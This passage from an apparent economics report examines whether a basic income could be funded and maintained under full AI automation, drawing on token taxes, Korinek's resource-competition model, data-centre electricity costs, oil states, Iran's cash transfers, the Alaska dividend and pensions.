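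Irwin and colleagues argue that token taxes would help these countries, because Greece or Argentina could tax its residents' use of AI even if the model ran in another country. The amounts would be small at first. If a country of 50 million people spent $5 billion a year on foreign AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise $10 per person. Paying each resident $1,200 a year at that rate would require annual AI spending of $12,000 per person. AI companies would probably raise their prices to cover some of the tax, so residents would pay part of it.

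The United States might retaliate as well. It threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw their taxes on digital services, many of which fell on American companies. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone. They cite the European Union's privacy and AI laws, which survived American opposition. But a poor country that depended on American AI to run its hospitals and ports would be in a weaker position than the EU.

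Other proposals would send money across borders. An opinion piece in Addis Fortune (2025) suggests an International AI Dividend Fund, which would collect a modest levy on the profits or computing of the largest AI and cloud companies and give the money to the countries that automation hurts most. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova also argues for a global dividend. Either scheme would need the consent of the governments that host the companies, and voters in those countries would have a competing claim on the money.

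Plan A includes a payment of this kind. According to Benzinga, the American government would pay about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year each, at an initial cost of $4.8 trillion a year. The average payment would rise to $10,000 by 2035, a hundredth of what each American would receive. China would not take part because it would have its own AI boom. A commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* says the designers made the foreign payment smaller only to keep the scenario plausible. Even $1,200 a year would greatly help people in the poorest countries, but they would depend on a foreign legislature they could not vote for.

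Countries could also try to own some of the machines. Pentland, in *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI*, expects the countries that do best to build shared digital infrastructure and AI suited to local markets instead of waiting for a superpower to set the rules. That would give them something to tax if local businesses chose these systems over foreign ones. Alternatively, a state fund could buy shares in chip and AI companies around the world. Paying each person $1,200 a year from a 4 per cent return would take $30,000 of shares per person, far more than most poor countries could save.

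### What would settle the question

For rich countries, the most useful evidence would be how much tax they collect on income from AI and robots, including profits that companies report in tax havens. If a country collected a third of that income for several years and companies kept building data centres there as quickly as in similar countries with lower taxes, an income floor funded by taxes on capital would look practical. If construction moved elsewhere, governments would need to agree on minimum tax rates with other countries or rely more on taxes tied to sales.

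Spending on tokens as a share of GDP would help settle the disagreement between Irwin and colleagues and Growiec and colleagues. A token tax could last if usage grew at least as fast as prices fell. If token spending shrank but chip rents did not, governments should tax the hardware. They should also track household consumption as a share of output. If that share fell, they would have reason to move from consumption taxes to capital taxes before revenue ran short.

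The decisive test for countries without AI companies would be whether one of their governments was politically able to tax foreign AI services heavily enough to pay for a meaningful benefit, and to keep the tax when the United States threatened tariffs.

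## Would the income still buy food, housing and energy?

Even if taxes funded an income for everyone, people could run short of necessities if prices rose faster than the payment. The main reason to expect such a price rise is that machines need some of the same resources as people. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," the economist Anton Korinek told Darden Ideas to Action, a business school publication.

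### How multiplying agents could price people out

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as things that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats them alike. People and AI agents both supply work, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. The simplest version of the model is:

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1 − α)

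Y is output and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m measure how productive each is, and α is the share of income that the resource earns. Each group's numbers hold steady at a certain level of upkeep.

Agents multiply as long as an additional agent's work is worth more than its upkeep, whether human owners build them for profit or they copy themselves. Each new agent adds work but no land, so an hour of work becomes worth less and an acre of land worth more. Agents stop multiplying when each earns only its upkeep, and start again when engineers make them more productive.

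The table shows this process for a worker who earns $20,000 a year and pays $5,000 a year for land, in an economy where half of all income goes to landowners. The amounts are in constant prices for the goods the economy produces.

| Productivity of each agent | Total work done | Output | Worker's pay | Rent for the same land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
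| 4 | 16 | 4 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

After one doubling, rent takes the worker's whole wage. After a second doubling, it also takes the whole of a guaranteed $20,000 income.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how people might experience this. At first, agents mostly use things that people hardly use, such as silicon, and people benefit from cheap goods. Programmers and owners of intellectual property do especially well. Later, there are enough agents to push up the price of land and energy. People wouldn't necessarily starve, but they might decide they couldn't afford the space and education that children need, and the population would shrink.

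Korinek finds that human numbers fall towards zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People own everything, including the machines, and agents receive only their upkeep.
- Agents have no use for the resources that go into what people consume.
- Agents need something that only human labour can provide.

Under the first condition, people collect all the rent and are better off with the machines than without them. But the model treats people as a single group, so a landlord's gain cancels a tenant's loss. Even if people owned all the land, most of them could still struggle to pay the rent.

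*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists steering technological development as a possible remedy, alongside the guaranteed income and unsellable holdings that Korinek proposed with Stiglitz.

### Who gains, and who could compensate the losers

Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to earn nearly all income under full automation, because nothing in their framework is permanently scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider inputs that are permanently scarce, such as land. They assume that machines can replace workers perfectly, so adding a machine lowers wages and raises the earnings of whatever input workers and machines both use. If that input is factories, investors build more of them, and wages can return to their old level. But nobody can make more land, so if the input is land, real wages fall and landowners take the gains.

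Workers can end up worse off even if their wages stay the same. Rich owners may outbid them for homes near a city centre, leaving them with longer journeys to work.

Because landowners gain more than workers lose, a tax could in principle leave everybody better off. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion and landowners $40 billion. Machines then raise output to $150 billion, net of their upkeep, but wages fall to $40 billion while rents rise to $110 billion. If the government taxes landowners $30 billion and gives it to workers, workers end up with $70 billion and landowners with $80 billion, both more than before. The land tax itself would not reduce output.

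Compensation also has to cover higher prices. If the workers lost $20 billion in wages and their rents rose by $15 billion, they would need at least $35 billion to be no worse off. Landowners could still afford that. A land tax raises little today, but its revenue would grow with the rents that people needed help to pay.

### Cheap goods do not always make land expensive

Automation might also raise rents by leaving people with more money to spend on land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that this depends on how much more people buy as goods get cheaper. In Song's model, the rent on a fixed resource rises only if total spending on automated goods falls.

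Suppose a society has 100 units of resources and uses 60 of them to make automated goods. People divide their remaining spending equally between land and everything else, so land earns 40. Automation then halves the cost of making each automated good.

| Quantity of automated goods people now buy | Resources that go into them | Total rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 45 | 55 |
| Twice as much | 60 | 40 |
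| 3 times as much | 90 | 10 |

People can eat only so much, so cheaper food would probably leave them with more to spend on housing. Cheaper AI services might leave them with less if they used far more of those services.

Song's result doesn't refute Korinek's, because Song's model assumes that automated goods take no land to make and that machines buy nothing for themselves. In reality, a threefold rise in AI use would require more data centres and power stations, which would compete for land and energy.

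Song also shows that redistribution can push up rents. If the state moves $1,000 from an owner to a tenant, and the owner would have spent $50 of it on land while the tenant spends $300, demand for land rises by $250. That demand leads to more housing where builders can add homes, but elsewhere part of a basic income ends up with landlords.

### Which prices the payment should follow

In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. In a lecture of the same title, he argued that wages will probably fall faster than energy prices, and that food takes a lot of energy to produce. A fall in average prices would therefore help little if someone spends most of their income on rent and groceries.

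Suppose a household receives $20,000 a year. It spends $8,000 on goods that depend heavily on scarce resources and $12,000 on everything else. The scarce goods then triple in price, while the others become 90 per cent cheaper.

| | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce-resource goods | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Other goods | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Whole basket | $20,000 | $25,200 |

If the government adjusts the payment using a price index that gives scarce goods a weight of only 20 per cent, the index falls by 32 per cent (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.68). The payment drops to $13,600, which buys little more than half of the basket, so the household can't pay for its food and rent.

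This could happen because consumer price indexes usually weight goods by total spending, so households that spend more count for more. As the rich grew richer, their purchases would increasingly determine the index. An index of everything the economy produces would be even worse, because it would include chips and robots. Korinek expects the goods that machines use to fall in price faster than the goods that people use.

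A guarantee should therefore follow the cost of what its recipients buy, including local rents, and statisticians should update that basket often. A fixed basket would overcompensate people slightly, because they can insulate their homes or switch to foods that take less land, though they can't replace food and shelter with cheap software.

The same rule would save the government money if scarce goods didn't rise in price. The household's basket would then cost $9,200, less than half its previous cost. The prices of land and energy therefore greatly affect both the cost of an income floor and the people who live on it.

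### The case that resources will stay cheap

Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of the world's income. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, find no upward or downward trend in that share over the past half century, while the world's population doubled. If resources were becoming a severe bottleneck, that share should have grown.

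Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time even under full automation. They expect it to approach 100 per cent only if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. It is also unclear which resource would become the bottleneck. Korinek mentions energy and rare earths in his lecture but doesn't settle on either. The economist Alex Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggests that services people value because a human provides them will be scarce, which would help workers by giving them something to sell.

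The 5 per cent figure warrants caution because it covers minerals, fossil fuels, timber, cropland and pasture but leaves out urban land, which matters most for housing. Eden and Kuruc also base their forecast on the expectation that the human population will stay close to its historical range, so the forecast is of little use for an economy with trillions of agents.

Resource prices can rise even if the share of income that goes to resources stays flat. If output grew tenfold and land still earned the same percentage, landowners would collect ten times as much for the same land. People whose incomes grew with output could pay the higher rents, but people on a payment fixed in real terms could not. In the past, miners and farmers kept prices down by finding more resources and using them better. If that stopped working, an income floor linked to output per head would protect people, provided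 that the resource share stayed flat.

### How much people would need

For a basic living standard that gave 8.2 billion people as much electricity as Americans use at home, about 4,000 kilowatt-hours each a year, the world would need roughly 3.7 terawatts of continuous power. That is slightly more electricity than it generates now. Eating 2,500 kilocalories a day each, those people would consume food energy equivalent to about 1 terawatt. Growing, processing, transporting and cooking the food would take another 10 terawatts, using a generous allowance of ten units of energy for each unit in the food.

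The total is about 14 terawatts, or 70 per cent of the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses today for all purposes. But about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. The world's energy use equals nearer 0.01 per cent of that than the 0.1 per cent Korinek and Stiglitz give, so there is ten times more room for growth than they suggest.

If machines multiplied the energy supply by 20, to 400 terawatts, everyone's food and household energy would take only 3.5 per cent of it. Energy would not become cheap as a result, because its price depends on what other buyers will pay, but the guarantee would be affordable relative to the economy. A levy of 3.6 per cent on everyone else's energy use would cover people's needs whatever energy cost. At today's level of supply, the same guarantee would take most of the world's energy.

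Rapid growth would eventually reach physical limits. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growing at 10 per cent a year, it would take about 95 years. Waste heat would become a serious problem well before then, unless machines moved into space.

Land could become scarce much sooner. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over the year. Producing 400 terawatts this way would cover 40 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of the world's land. Farming already uses about a third. Nuclear fusion or solar power from space would ease the competition for land if either became practical.

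Food prices would rise much less than farm rents, because land is only part of the cost of food. If land accounts for 5 cents of a $1 loaf, a tenfold increase in rent raises the price to $1.45. People could also eat less meat, which would reduce the land needed, since most farmland is pasture.

### What data centres have done to electricity bills

Data centres are an early test of whether demand from machines raises people's costs. The average price American households pay for electricity rose from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2016 to nearly 20 cents in 2026, according to Penn State. The price roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to T&D World's *Columbia Study*. The study, which had support from Google's charitable arm, attributes rising prices more to ageing equipment, protection against extreme weather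 and volatile gas prices than to data centres.

A new data centre can lower other customers' electricity bills if the grid needs no new equipment to serve it. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours and the grid needs no new equipment, the price falls to 8 cents. If serving the data centre requires new lines and substations that cost $500 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the price rises to 12 cents.

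Until recently, the first outcome seems to have been more common. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that growth in electricity demand was associated with lower retail prices, according to AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) finds no evidence that costs shifted onto households. A working paper by Rana, Kaps and Netessine does find a small increase, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. It examined 385 data centres and 42 utilities, and estimates that data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4 per cent of the total rise. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more each month.

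The effect is much larger where power is already short. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*. For 2028/29, a cap held it at $325. Without the cap, it would have reached $554.72. Even at these prices, PJM could not secure as much capacity as it wanted.

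PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Those auctions cover four years of supply, so the $29.4 billion comes to about $110 per resident per year, part of which businesses pay. Plant closures and changes to the auction rules also raised prices. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), which examines the price jump between the first two of those auctions. Data centres account for about half of that jump, according to the coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026).

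Some of these costs have reached households. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that Marylanders pay $168 to $216 more a year, mainly because of data centres. In New Jersey, one large utility's typical monthly bill rose by $26.87 in June 2025. Regulators there called PJM's auction the main cause, but did not say how much of the increase came from data centres.

Billing rules also affect what households pay. Data centres caused $8.25 billion of costs on four large grids in 2025 but paid only $3.12 billion, according to a Cornell University study published in November 2026 and described in Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Utilities often divide the cost of new lines according to past electricity use, and planned data centres have none. The study also estimates that data centres raised wholesale prices by almost 20 per cent in the southern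 San Francisco Bay Area and by nearly 17 per cent around Dallas and Fort Worth, CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports. It found no significant change in New York, which has fewer data centres. Household bills rise by less than wholesale prices because they also include the cost of local wires.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they measure. National averages up to 2025 include many places with spare capacity, while the Cornell study and PJM's monitor look at crowded grids and at costs that may take years to reach bills. ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill* cites research suggesting that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average bill by 8 per cent by 2030, and by over 25 per cent in parts of Virginia. On a $150 monthly bill, an 8 per cent rise would add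 $144 a year, about 1 per cent of an income at the one-person poverty line, and a 25 per cent rise would add $450, about 3 per cent.

So far, this supports only part of Korinek's argument. Richer buyers can raise the price of a necessity when supply grows slowly, and households can end up paying for equipment they don't need. But the shortage is of power plants and cables, and companies can build more of both. If AI companies instead need less power than expected, the remaining customers would have to share the cost of the unused capacity, according to an expert quoted in Fortune (2026).

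### Whether land prices show the same pressure

Land outside cities was still cheap at the end of 2025. Trammell and Patel found that pasture in Montana cost about $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres. A large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, so its builder could outbid any farmer or family for a site. But data centres need few sites, and most land is far from the cables and customers they depend on.

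That could change if machines needed vastly more power. An acre of solar panels producing 10 watts per square metre would generate about 355,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At a profit of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, it would earn more than $3,500 a year, nearly four times the price of an acre of that pasture. If a nearby data centre could use the electricity, few ranchers would turn down a solar developer's offer for their land.

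Urban land is harder to predict. Korinek cited expensive land in Silicon Valley as a possible early sign of competition from machines, but highly paid people were also bidding for homes there. Trammell and Patel expect being near other people to add less to property values. If few people commuted and robots could build houses cheaply, someone on a basic income might live comfortably in a small town but still be unable to afford a home near their family or a specialist hospital.

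### What would settle the question

If PJM's prices fall over the next decade once companies have built more power plants, the current shortage was temporary. If they stay high even though supply has grown quickly, demand from machines is probably growing faster than builders can meet it. Billing rules can hide or exaggerate the effect on households, so researchers should compare household bills in states that make data centres pay for their own equipment with bills in states that don't.

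The best measure for land would be the share of income that goes to all natural resources, including urban land. Economists could also test Song's prediction by checking whether rents rise most where total spending on automated goods falls. If rents rose even where that spending held steady, the machines' own demand for land would be a likely cause.

Governments could learn the most by publishing the cost of a basic basket for people on low incomes alongside the general price index. Indexing payments to general inflation would be enough to protect an absolute standard of living if the two moved together, but it would leave people poorer every year if the basket's cost kept rising faster than the index.

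## Do governments keep paying people whose work they do not need?

A payment that follows the price of food and rent protects people only while the government keeps making it. Pessimists expect the payment to shrink once governments no longer need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. No state has reached that point, but some have needed less from their people than others. Oil states raise much of their money without taxing wages, and rich democracies support millions of people who are too old or too ill to work.

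### Oil and democracy

Political scientists have argued for 25 years about whether oil makes governments less answerable to their people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier forms of government. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East and among exporters of other minerals.

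Ross found some support for three explanations. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also afford more police and soldiers. And a country can get rich from oil without moving many people into the schools, factories and offices where they learn to organise.

Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because a dictator who ruins every other industry will make the country look dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using records from 1800 to 2006. It plotted democracy against resource income for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on up to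 163 countries also found no sign that oil had made governments less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil harms democracy by making rulers rich, the harm should appear only after this shift.

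From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Oil countries also became somewhat more democratic in this period, but much more slowly than countries without oil. Because Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, they found no sign that oil harmed democracy.

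The size of the effect is uncertain. When the data are split at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. When they are split at 1984, it lowers the score by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried other measures of democracy and other groups of countries, and found no robust long-run effect. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

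*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Ross's review of hundreds of studies, concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. This finding is narrower than the original claim, but it has held up best. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democracies. That should reassure people in democracies more than people in China. But most democracies with oil still collect a great deal of tax from workers, so their experience doesn't show what happens when a government can do without that tax.

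### Who gets paid in oil states

A government can deny people a vote and still pay them well. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and schooling, subsidised housing and, in many cases, a comfortable government job. In early 2011 Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food.

Migrants do most of the work in these countries but get far less than citizens. Qatar's minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and lodging. The minimum pension for a Qatari citizen is at least 15 times as much. Employers need migrants as a group, but that does not protect individual workers. An employer can replace any one of them with someone else from Nepal or Bangladesh, and can send home those who complain.

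Rulers can't expel citizens as easily as foreign workers, and they have reason to fear them. As protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, public-sector pay and other benefits. After oil prices fell, the government cut public employees' allowances in 2016, then restored them within a year. In 2020 it stopped a cost-of-living allowance and tripled the sales tax to 15 per cent. Citizens kept a high standard of living, but the king could raise or lower it.

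The king's caution might disappear if machines could put down a revolt. Gulf rulers already rely partly on foreign soldiers and police, but they still need those people to obey orders. Their generosity is evidence that a state can support citizens whose work it hardly needs, but not that a state with nothing to fear from its citizens would do so.

Citizenship can also be taken away. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and a year later the news agency AFP counted more than 37,000 people who had lost their nationality since August 2024. Most were women who had gained it by marriage. The government said these women would keep their social benefits, but they now receive them at its discretion, not by right as citizens.

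Poorer oil exporters have much less to share per person. At $70 a barrel, Kuwait's output of roughly 2.5 million barrels a day is worth about $41,000 a year for each citizen. Nigeria's output of about 1.5 million barrels a day is worth about $170 a year for each of its people, so even an honest and generous Nigerian government could not pay everyone enough to live on from oil.

Equatorial Guinea is better evidence for the pessimists. During its oil boom it was one of Africa's richest countries per person, yet Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the government had spent far more on building projects than on health and education. The president's son bought a mansion in Malibu. The government had the money to provide for its small population, but little reason to fear losing power if it didn't.

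Norway and Botswana are the usual examples of countries that did well from natural resources, and van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why they succeeded when so many others did badly. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil, and Botswana held elections before it found diamonds. But Norway's government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and still needs nurses, engineers and taxpayers. Its record therefore shows that voters can control a windfall while the government also needs their work and taxes.

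### How Iran's cash payment lost its value

In December 2010 Iran's government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept low for decades. To compensate people, it paid 455,000 rials a month for almost every resident, including children. That was about $45 at the official exchange rate and more than a quarter of the median household's income per person. The payments cost more than the higher prices brought in, and the government borrowed to cover part of the difference.

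The law did not raise the payment with prices, and the government left it at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. By early 2014 the money bought less than half as much as at the start, and by 2020 about a sixth as much.

Iran's government never dared to abolish the payment. In 2014 it asked people who didn't need the money to give it up, but about 73 million of the country's roughly 77 million people applied to keep it. Most of the reduction in its value then came from inflation. It is hard to organise a protest against a payment losing a few per cent of its value each month, whereas Iranians did protest in 2019 when the price of petrol rose overnight.

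Iran's government added new payments when it wanted people to accept another rise in prices. During the 2019 protests, it began paying about 60 million people a supplement, and its forces killed hundreds of people while putting the protests down. In 2022, as it ended a subsidy for imported food, it replaced the old payment with one of 3 to 4 million rials a month for most people. High inflation then began to erode that payment too.

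Iranians still worked during these years. Sanctions also badly damaged the government's finances, so the payment might have shrunk under any government. The case is most useful as a warning that even a very popular universal payment needs to be indexed.

### The Alaska dividend

Alaska is a better test, because it has free elections and a fund that has kept growing. In 1976, when oil was about to make the state rich, voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund through an amendment to the state constitution that requires at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues to go into the fund. The state can invest this principal but not spend it. The income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

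In 1980 the legislature decided to use some of the income to pay residents a dividend, with more for those who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newcomers unequally, so the state made the payments equal and sent out the first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982.

A formula in state law set the amount. Officials added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21 per cent of the total, and divided half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion a year, 21 per cent of the five-year total would be $5.25 billion, and half of that, split among 625,000 people, would be $4,200 each. Because the formula averaged income over five years, one bad year in the markets had little effect on the payment.

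The state followed the formula for more than three decades. Then oil prices fell, reducing the revenue that paid for most of Alaska's government. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. The legislature did not override the veto, and Alaskans received $1,022 each.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017), they argued that the dividend law fell under the words "unless otherwise provided by law", so the money should go to residents automatically, without an annual vote that a governor could veto.

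The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in August 2017, in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. Alaska's constitution bars legislators from reserving revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature to weigh all the state's needs every year. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out, and found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to allow more. The dividend therefore needs the legislature's approval every year, and the governor can veto it. The court stressed that it was not deciding whether the dividend was a good policy.

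The formula is still in state law, but legislators now ignore it.

| Year | Paid to each resident | Under the formula | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,000 | 51% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | over $2,300 | under 48% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | about $3,900 | 34% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,800 | 32% |

The 2016 figures follow from the court's account. The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), the 2023 figures from Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*, and the 2025 figures from Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025). The 2026 figure, which includes $200 to help with energy bills, comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

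After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). A family of four received $4,000 that year, $11,200 less than the formula would have given them.

### What competed for Alaska's money

The fund itself was financially sound. It held about $83 billion in 2025, and the legislature had no power to spend the principal. Since 2018 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay for public services as well as dividends. It may withdraw 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year. Dividends accounted for 37.6 per cent of the withdrawal in the 2019 budget year and 25 per cent in 2025, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025). In the 2026 budget year their share was 18 per cent.

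Most of the rest went to ordinary public services. Chilkat Valley News reported that the fund now pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in a normal year. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed following the formula in 2026. This would have cost $2.37 billion, compared with $685 million for the previous dividend. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) shows that this was more than the governor planned to spend from general state funds on either education ($1.41 billion) or health ($1.05 billion). His proposal would have left a deficit of about $1.5 billion.

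The money saved by paying smaller dividends mostly replaced lost oil revenue rather than funding a great expansion of government. Spending on state agencies rose by 5.5 per cent between the 2015 and 2026 budget years, but fell by 16.6 per cent after inflation.

A shortage of money doesn't explain everything. In the spring of 2026 the war in Iran pushed the price of Alaskan oil from an average of $67 a barrel to well over $100. Will Stapp, a Republican legislator who wanted larger dividends, said "We are absolutely swimming in money" in the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. The majority gave residents the extra $200 and put most of the windfall into schools, infrastructure and other programmes.

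Legislators could also have brought back the state income tax, which Alaska has not had since 1980. Cutting the dividend takes the same sum from rich and poor. A loss of $2,800 is 14 per cent of a $20,000 income, but only 1.4 per cent of a $200,000 income. An income tax would have put more of the burden on high earners, who preferred to lose part of their dividend.

Voters did resist, electing Dunleavy governor in 2018 after he promised full dividends. The following year he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including a large part of the state university's budget, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. He restored some of the money. Alaskans wanted the dividend, but many also wanted the services and few wanted a tax.

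Elections may still have helped. Chilkat Valley News notes that since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. Payments rose from $1,114 in 2021 to $3,284 in 2022, from $1,312 in 2023 to $1,702 in 2024, and from $1,000 in 2025 to $1,200 in 2026. But that is only three elections, and oil prices soared in both 2022 and 2026, so the pattern could be partly luck.

Almost everyone in Alaska receives the state's dividend, and nearly all adults there can vote, yet legislators cut it to a quarter of the amount set by the formula. A payment can therefore be cut deeply even when most voters receive it. But Alaskans had not become less useful as workers in 2016, so the cut can't be an example of a government abandoning people it no longer needed. The money went to schools and health care, which also benefit the public, and residents have received a dividend every year since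 1982.

The dividend's small size also limits the comparison. A dividend of $1,000 is 6 per cent of the US poverty line for one person, and most Alaskans earn a wage. People might fight much harder for a payment that was their whole income. But a payment that large would take up most of the budget, so legislators short of money would have little else to cut.

### Why pensioners keep their money

Democracies have paid growing numbers of people who no longer work. Average public spending on pensions in OECD countries rose from about 6.5 per cent of GDP in 2000 to nearly 8 per cent in 2019. In the United States, the poverty rate among people aged 65 and over has fallen from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 10 per cent now, largely because of Social Security.

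Governments may pay pensions partly because older people vote, but that can't be the only reason, since dictatorships pay pensions too. In the United States, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. But the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that between 1960 and 1990, democracies spent about the same share of output on pensions as other countries with similar incomes and similar numbers of old people.

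Family ties are another reason for governments to keep paying people whose work they do not need. If the state stopped paying a widow's pension, her children would have to support her or watch her go hungry. The pension therefore helps workers as well as their parents, so even a dictator who cares only about workers has some reason to pay it. This reason would weaken under full automation, because the children would have no wages either.

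Most people also expect to grow old, so a young voter who supports pensions is protecting their own future income. Fewer expect to spend years on unemployment benefit. Britain's government froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020, while the state pension rose by about 8 per cent between 2016 and 2019. In the United States, Social Security has risen automatically with prices since 1975, while the federal grant that funds cash help for poor families has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996 and has lost more than half its value to inflation.

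Support for disabled people helps distinguish between these explanations, because disabled people are a minority and many voters do not expect to become disabled. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration reviewed the cases of Americans on disability insurance and stopped payments to nearly half a million. About 200,000 of them won their benefits back on appeal, several states refused to carry out the reviews, and in 1984 Congress voted without opposition to tighten the rules for stopping payments. In 2025 Britain's government dropped a plan to restrict its main disability benefit after more than 100 of its own MPs threatened to vote against it.

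People who have never been able to work probably come closest to the position everyone would be in under full automation. In the United States, disabled people with little or no work history can claim Supplemental Security Income, which pays at most $994 a month in 2026, three-quarters of the poverty line for one person. Workers who become disabled receive about $1,600 a month on average from the insurance they paid into.

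The government has kept paying people whose work it does not need, while keeping them poor. The smaller payment has lasted for more than 50 years and rises with prices. But people lose it if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that Congress has not raised since 1989.

The gap between the two payments suggests that many voters support pensions partly because they think pensioners have earned them. That belief would not do much to help people who had never had the chance to work. But these people would be a majority of voters instead of a small minority, and almost every family would include some of them. The decisive difference from today is who would pay. Workers now pay for pensions, and a government that neglected pensioners would anger workers too. Owners of machines might not mind if the government neglected the people they supported.

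### Why elites shared the vote

If votes help secure an income, it matters why people have them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten the rich only occasionally, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The rich can promise to share their money, but once the danger has passed they have no reason to pay.

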